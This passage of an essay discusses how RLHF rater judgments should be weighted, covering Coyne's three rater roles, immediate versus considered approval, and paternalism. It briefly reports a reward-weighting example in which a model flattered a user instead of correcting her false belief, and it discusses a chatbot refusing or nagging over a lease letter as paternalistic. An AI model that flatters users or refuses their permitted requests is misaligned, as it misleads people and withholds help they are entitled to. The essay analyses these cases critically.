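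Replacing the people as well as the mediator with AI would hide disagreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 real discussion groups and let the agents talk. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full consensus, depending on how Shao counted silent members and final answers. In comparisons that corrected for some of these differences, the rate for AI groups was 34 to 44 percentage points higher. The task was a logic puzzle, so the gap may differ for moral questions, but a simulated panel could easily reach a consensus that real people would not.

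### Why a rater's judgment should count

Whether the 20 raters who favour C deserve more influence than their numbers give them depends on why the developer is asking them, so no formula can settle it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

Under *extension*, raters stand in for the designers, who can't judge every answer themselves. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT fits this description. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn down rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If a rater in this role disagrees with a designer, the designer has no reason to defer to the rater.

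On the *evidence* view, designers learn from raters about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's attitude, such as whether people find a word offensive. On the *authority* view, raters have a right to decide because they represent the public, much as a legislature does. Designers then have a reason to follow the raters' verdict even if they think it is mistaken.

Coyne's roles concern whose judgment counts and why, not when they give it. The last column of the table therefore goes beyond Coyne's account.

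| Role | Suitable raters | What disagreement means | Target it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Usually error | Either, depending on which the designers want to copy |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Somebody is wrong | Considered judgment |
| Evidence about attitudes | A representative sample | Part of what the developer wants to measure | Immediate approval for reactions, considered judgment for standards people would defend |
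| Authority | A representative group chosen at random | A dispute to settle fairly | Usually a panel's considered judgment |

Elections bind people even though many voters decide quickly, so authority doesn't require deliberation. But Coyne mentions an argument by the philosopher David Estlund that we should respect a jury's verdict partly because of how the court selects jurors and partly because jurors tend to reach the truth. A jury that voted before the trial would give us only the first reason to respect its verdict.

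Mixing the roles can mislead the public. If a company recruits a representative panel but removes members who disagree with its staff, it can't honestly say that the public decided. Coyne warns that companies could use such arrangements to appear to hand over responsibility while keeping control. OpenAI's collective alignment project treated the public's views as evidence, because the company chose which proposals to adopt. Using public views this way is legitimate as long as the company says that is what it's doing.

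### The case for immediate approval

On some matters, a person's first reaction is the best judgment available. If the nurse finds a chatbot's jokes tiresome, no expert can prove to her that they are funny, and a weekend of discussion about humour would delay her answer without improving it. Coyne agrees that no tone is objectively correct, but gives designers the stronger claim to choose it, because the product is theirs and its tone affects their reputation. Designers would still have good commercial reasons to ask users what they like.

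Quick ratings are also cheap to collect, and developers can gather them from users on the current model's answers, even on subjects no panel would ever cover. They don't require a briefing, which somebody could slant. Considered judgments can also go out of date, as they did when participants in America in One Room drifted back towards their earlier opinions.

The most serious argument is about *paternalism*, overriding people's choices for their own good. The nurse is an adult who has said her mind is made up. If the chatbot withholds the letter because a wiser version of her would not want it, it treats her as unable to run her own life. "You would thank me later" is also hard to refute at the time, so a developer could use it to excuse imposing almost anything.

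These are good reasons not to replace every quick rating. But a chatbot can inform somebody without overriding them. If it points out that the lease runs for five years and then drafts the letter, it corrects the nurse's false belief and still does what she asked. Refusing to draft the letter, or repeating the warning every time she mentions the café, would be paternalistic. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) draw a similar line in politics. They want AI to "inform and enable choices, not make them".

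Training on immediate approval gives each user what most other raters liked at first sight, rather than what she chose herself. A nurse who wanted her calculations checked would get congratulations because other raters liked being congratulated. If the aim is to respect her choice, the chatbot should ask what kind of help she wants, or remember that she has asked for blunt advice before.

The charge of paternalism is also much stronger against a panel's judgment than against a user's own. If users say a month later that they wish the chatbot had mentioned the lease, a developer who trains on those ratings is applying a standard users set for themselves. The nurse may still differ from those users, but they judged as people in her position. If 500 citizens conclude that a mother should keep a steady job, they are judging a life none of them will have to live, and thinking carefully about it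 doesn't give them the right to decide for her.

A panel has a better claim to decide when the rule affects everyone. For example, citizens could reasonably decide whether chatbots should mention serious financial risks that a user hasn't asked about. Under that rule, the nurse would still make her own decision.

### Which target suits which behaviour

These arguments favour different targets for different kinds of behaviour:

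| Behaviour | Preferred target | Who judges | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Immediate approval | The user, within limits the designers set | Steerable |
| Personal advice | The user's own considered judgment, including hindsight where results come soon | People who received such advice | Steerable, with conditions stated |
| Contested politics | A panel's considered judgment about how the chatbot should behave | Citizens chosen by lot | Usually Overton |
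| Factual correction | Considered judgment with access to evidence | People who can check the claim | One answer where the evidence settles it |

A pleasant tone can lead raters to approve of bad content. To prevent this, a developer could have raters compare answers that make the same claims in different styles. The reward model would then learn which style people like without learning to prefer congratulations to a warning.

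For personal advice, users' later ratings are the closest available match to the nurse's own considered judgment. But some users never discover that an answer misled them, so someone who can check the answer's factual claims needs to judge those separately.

A rater may approve of an answer to a political question only because they agree with it. Asking a panel how a chatbot should handle a dispute is fairer than asking which side is right and training the chatbot to take that side. For example, if the dispute is about whether parents may gamble with family savings, a panel might decide that the chatbot should set out the main views and give its own opinion only if a user asks.

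Political and factual questions are harder to separate. Coyne's example of a politically controversial task is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but leaves the decision to raters with authority, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This seems to give a panel too much power. A panel may reasonably tell a chatbot not to offer political opinions, but if it could also stop the chatbot from stating well-established facts, a majority could hide any fact it disliked.

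The nurse's message about the lease involves all four kinds of behaviour. She has a fact wrong, she wants advice, she would like some warmth, and people disagree about what she owes her children. Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for each quality from raters suited to judge it, but the developer still has to weight the ratings and combine them into one reward. In the invented example based on GPT-4o, a modest change in the weights made the model agree with her more often than it corrected her. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide what she hears, even if the right people supplied every rating. Coyne suggests asking about the weights, as about the ratings, whether they should follow the designers' wishes, the best evidence or a decision by the public.
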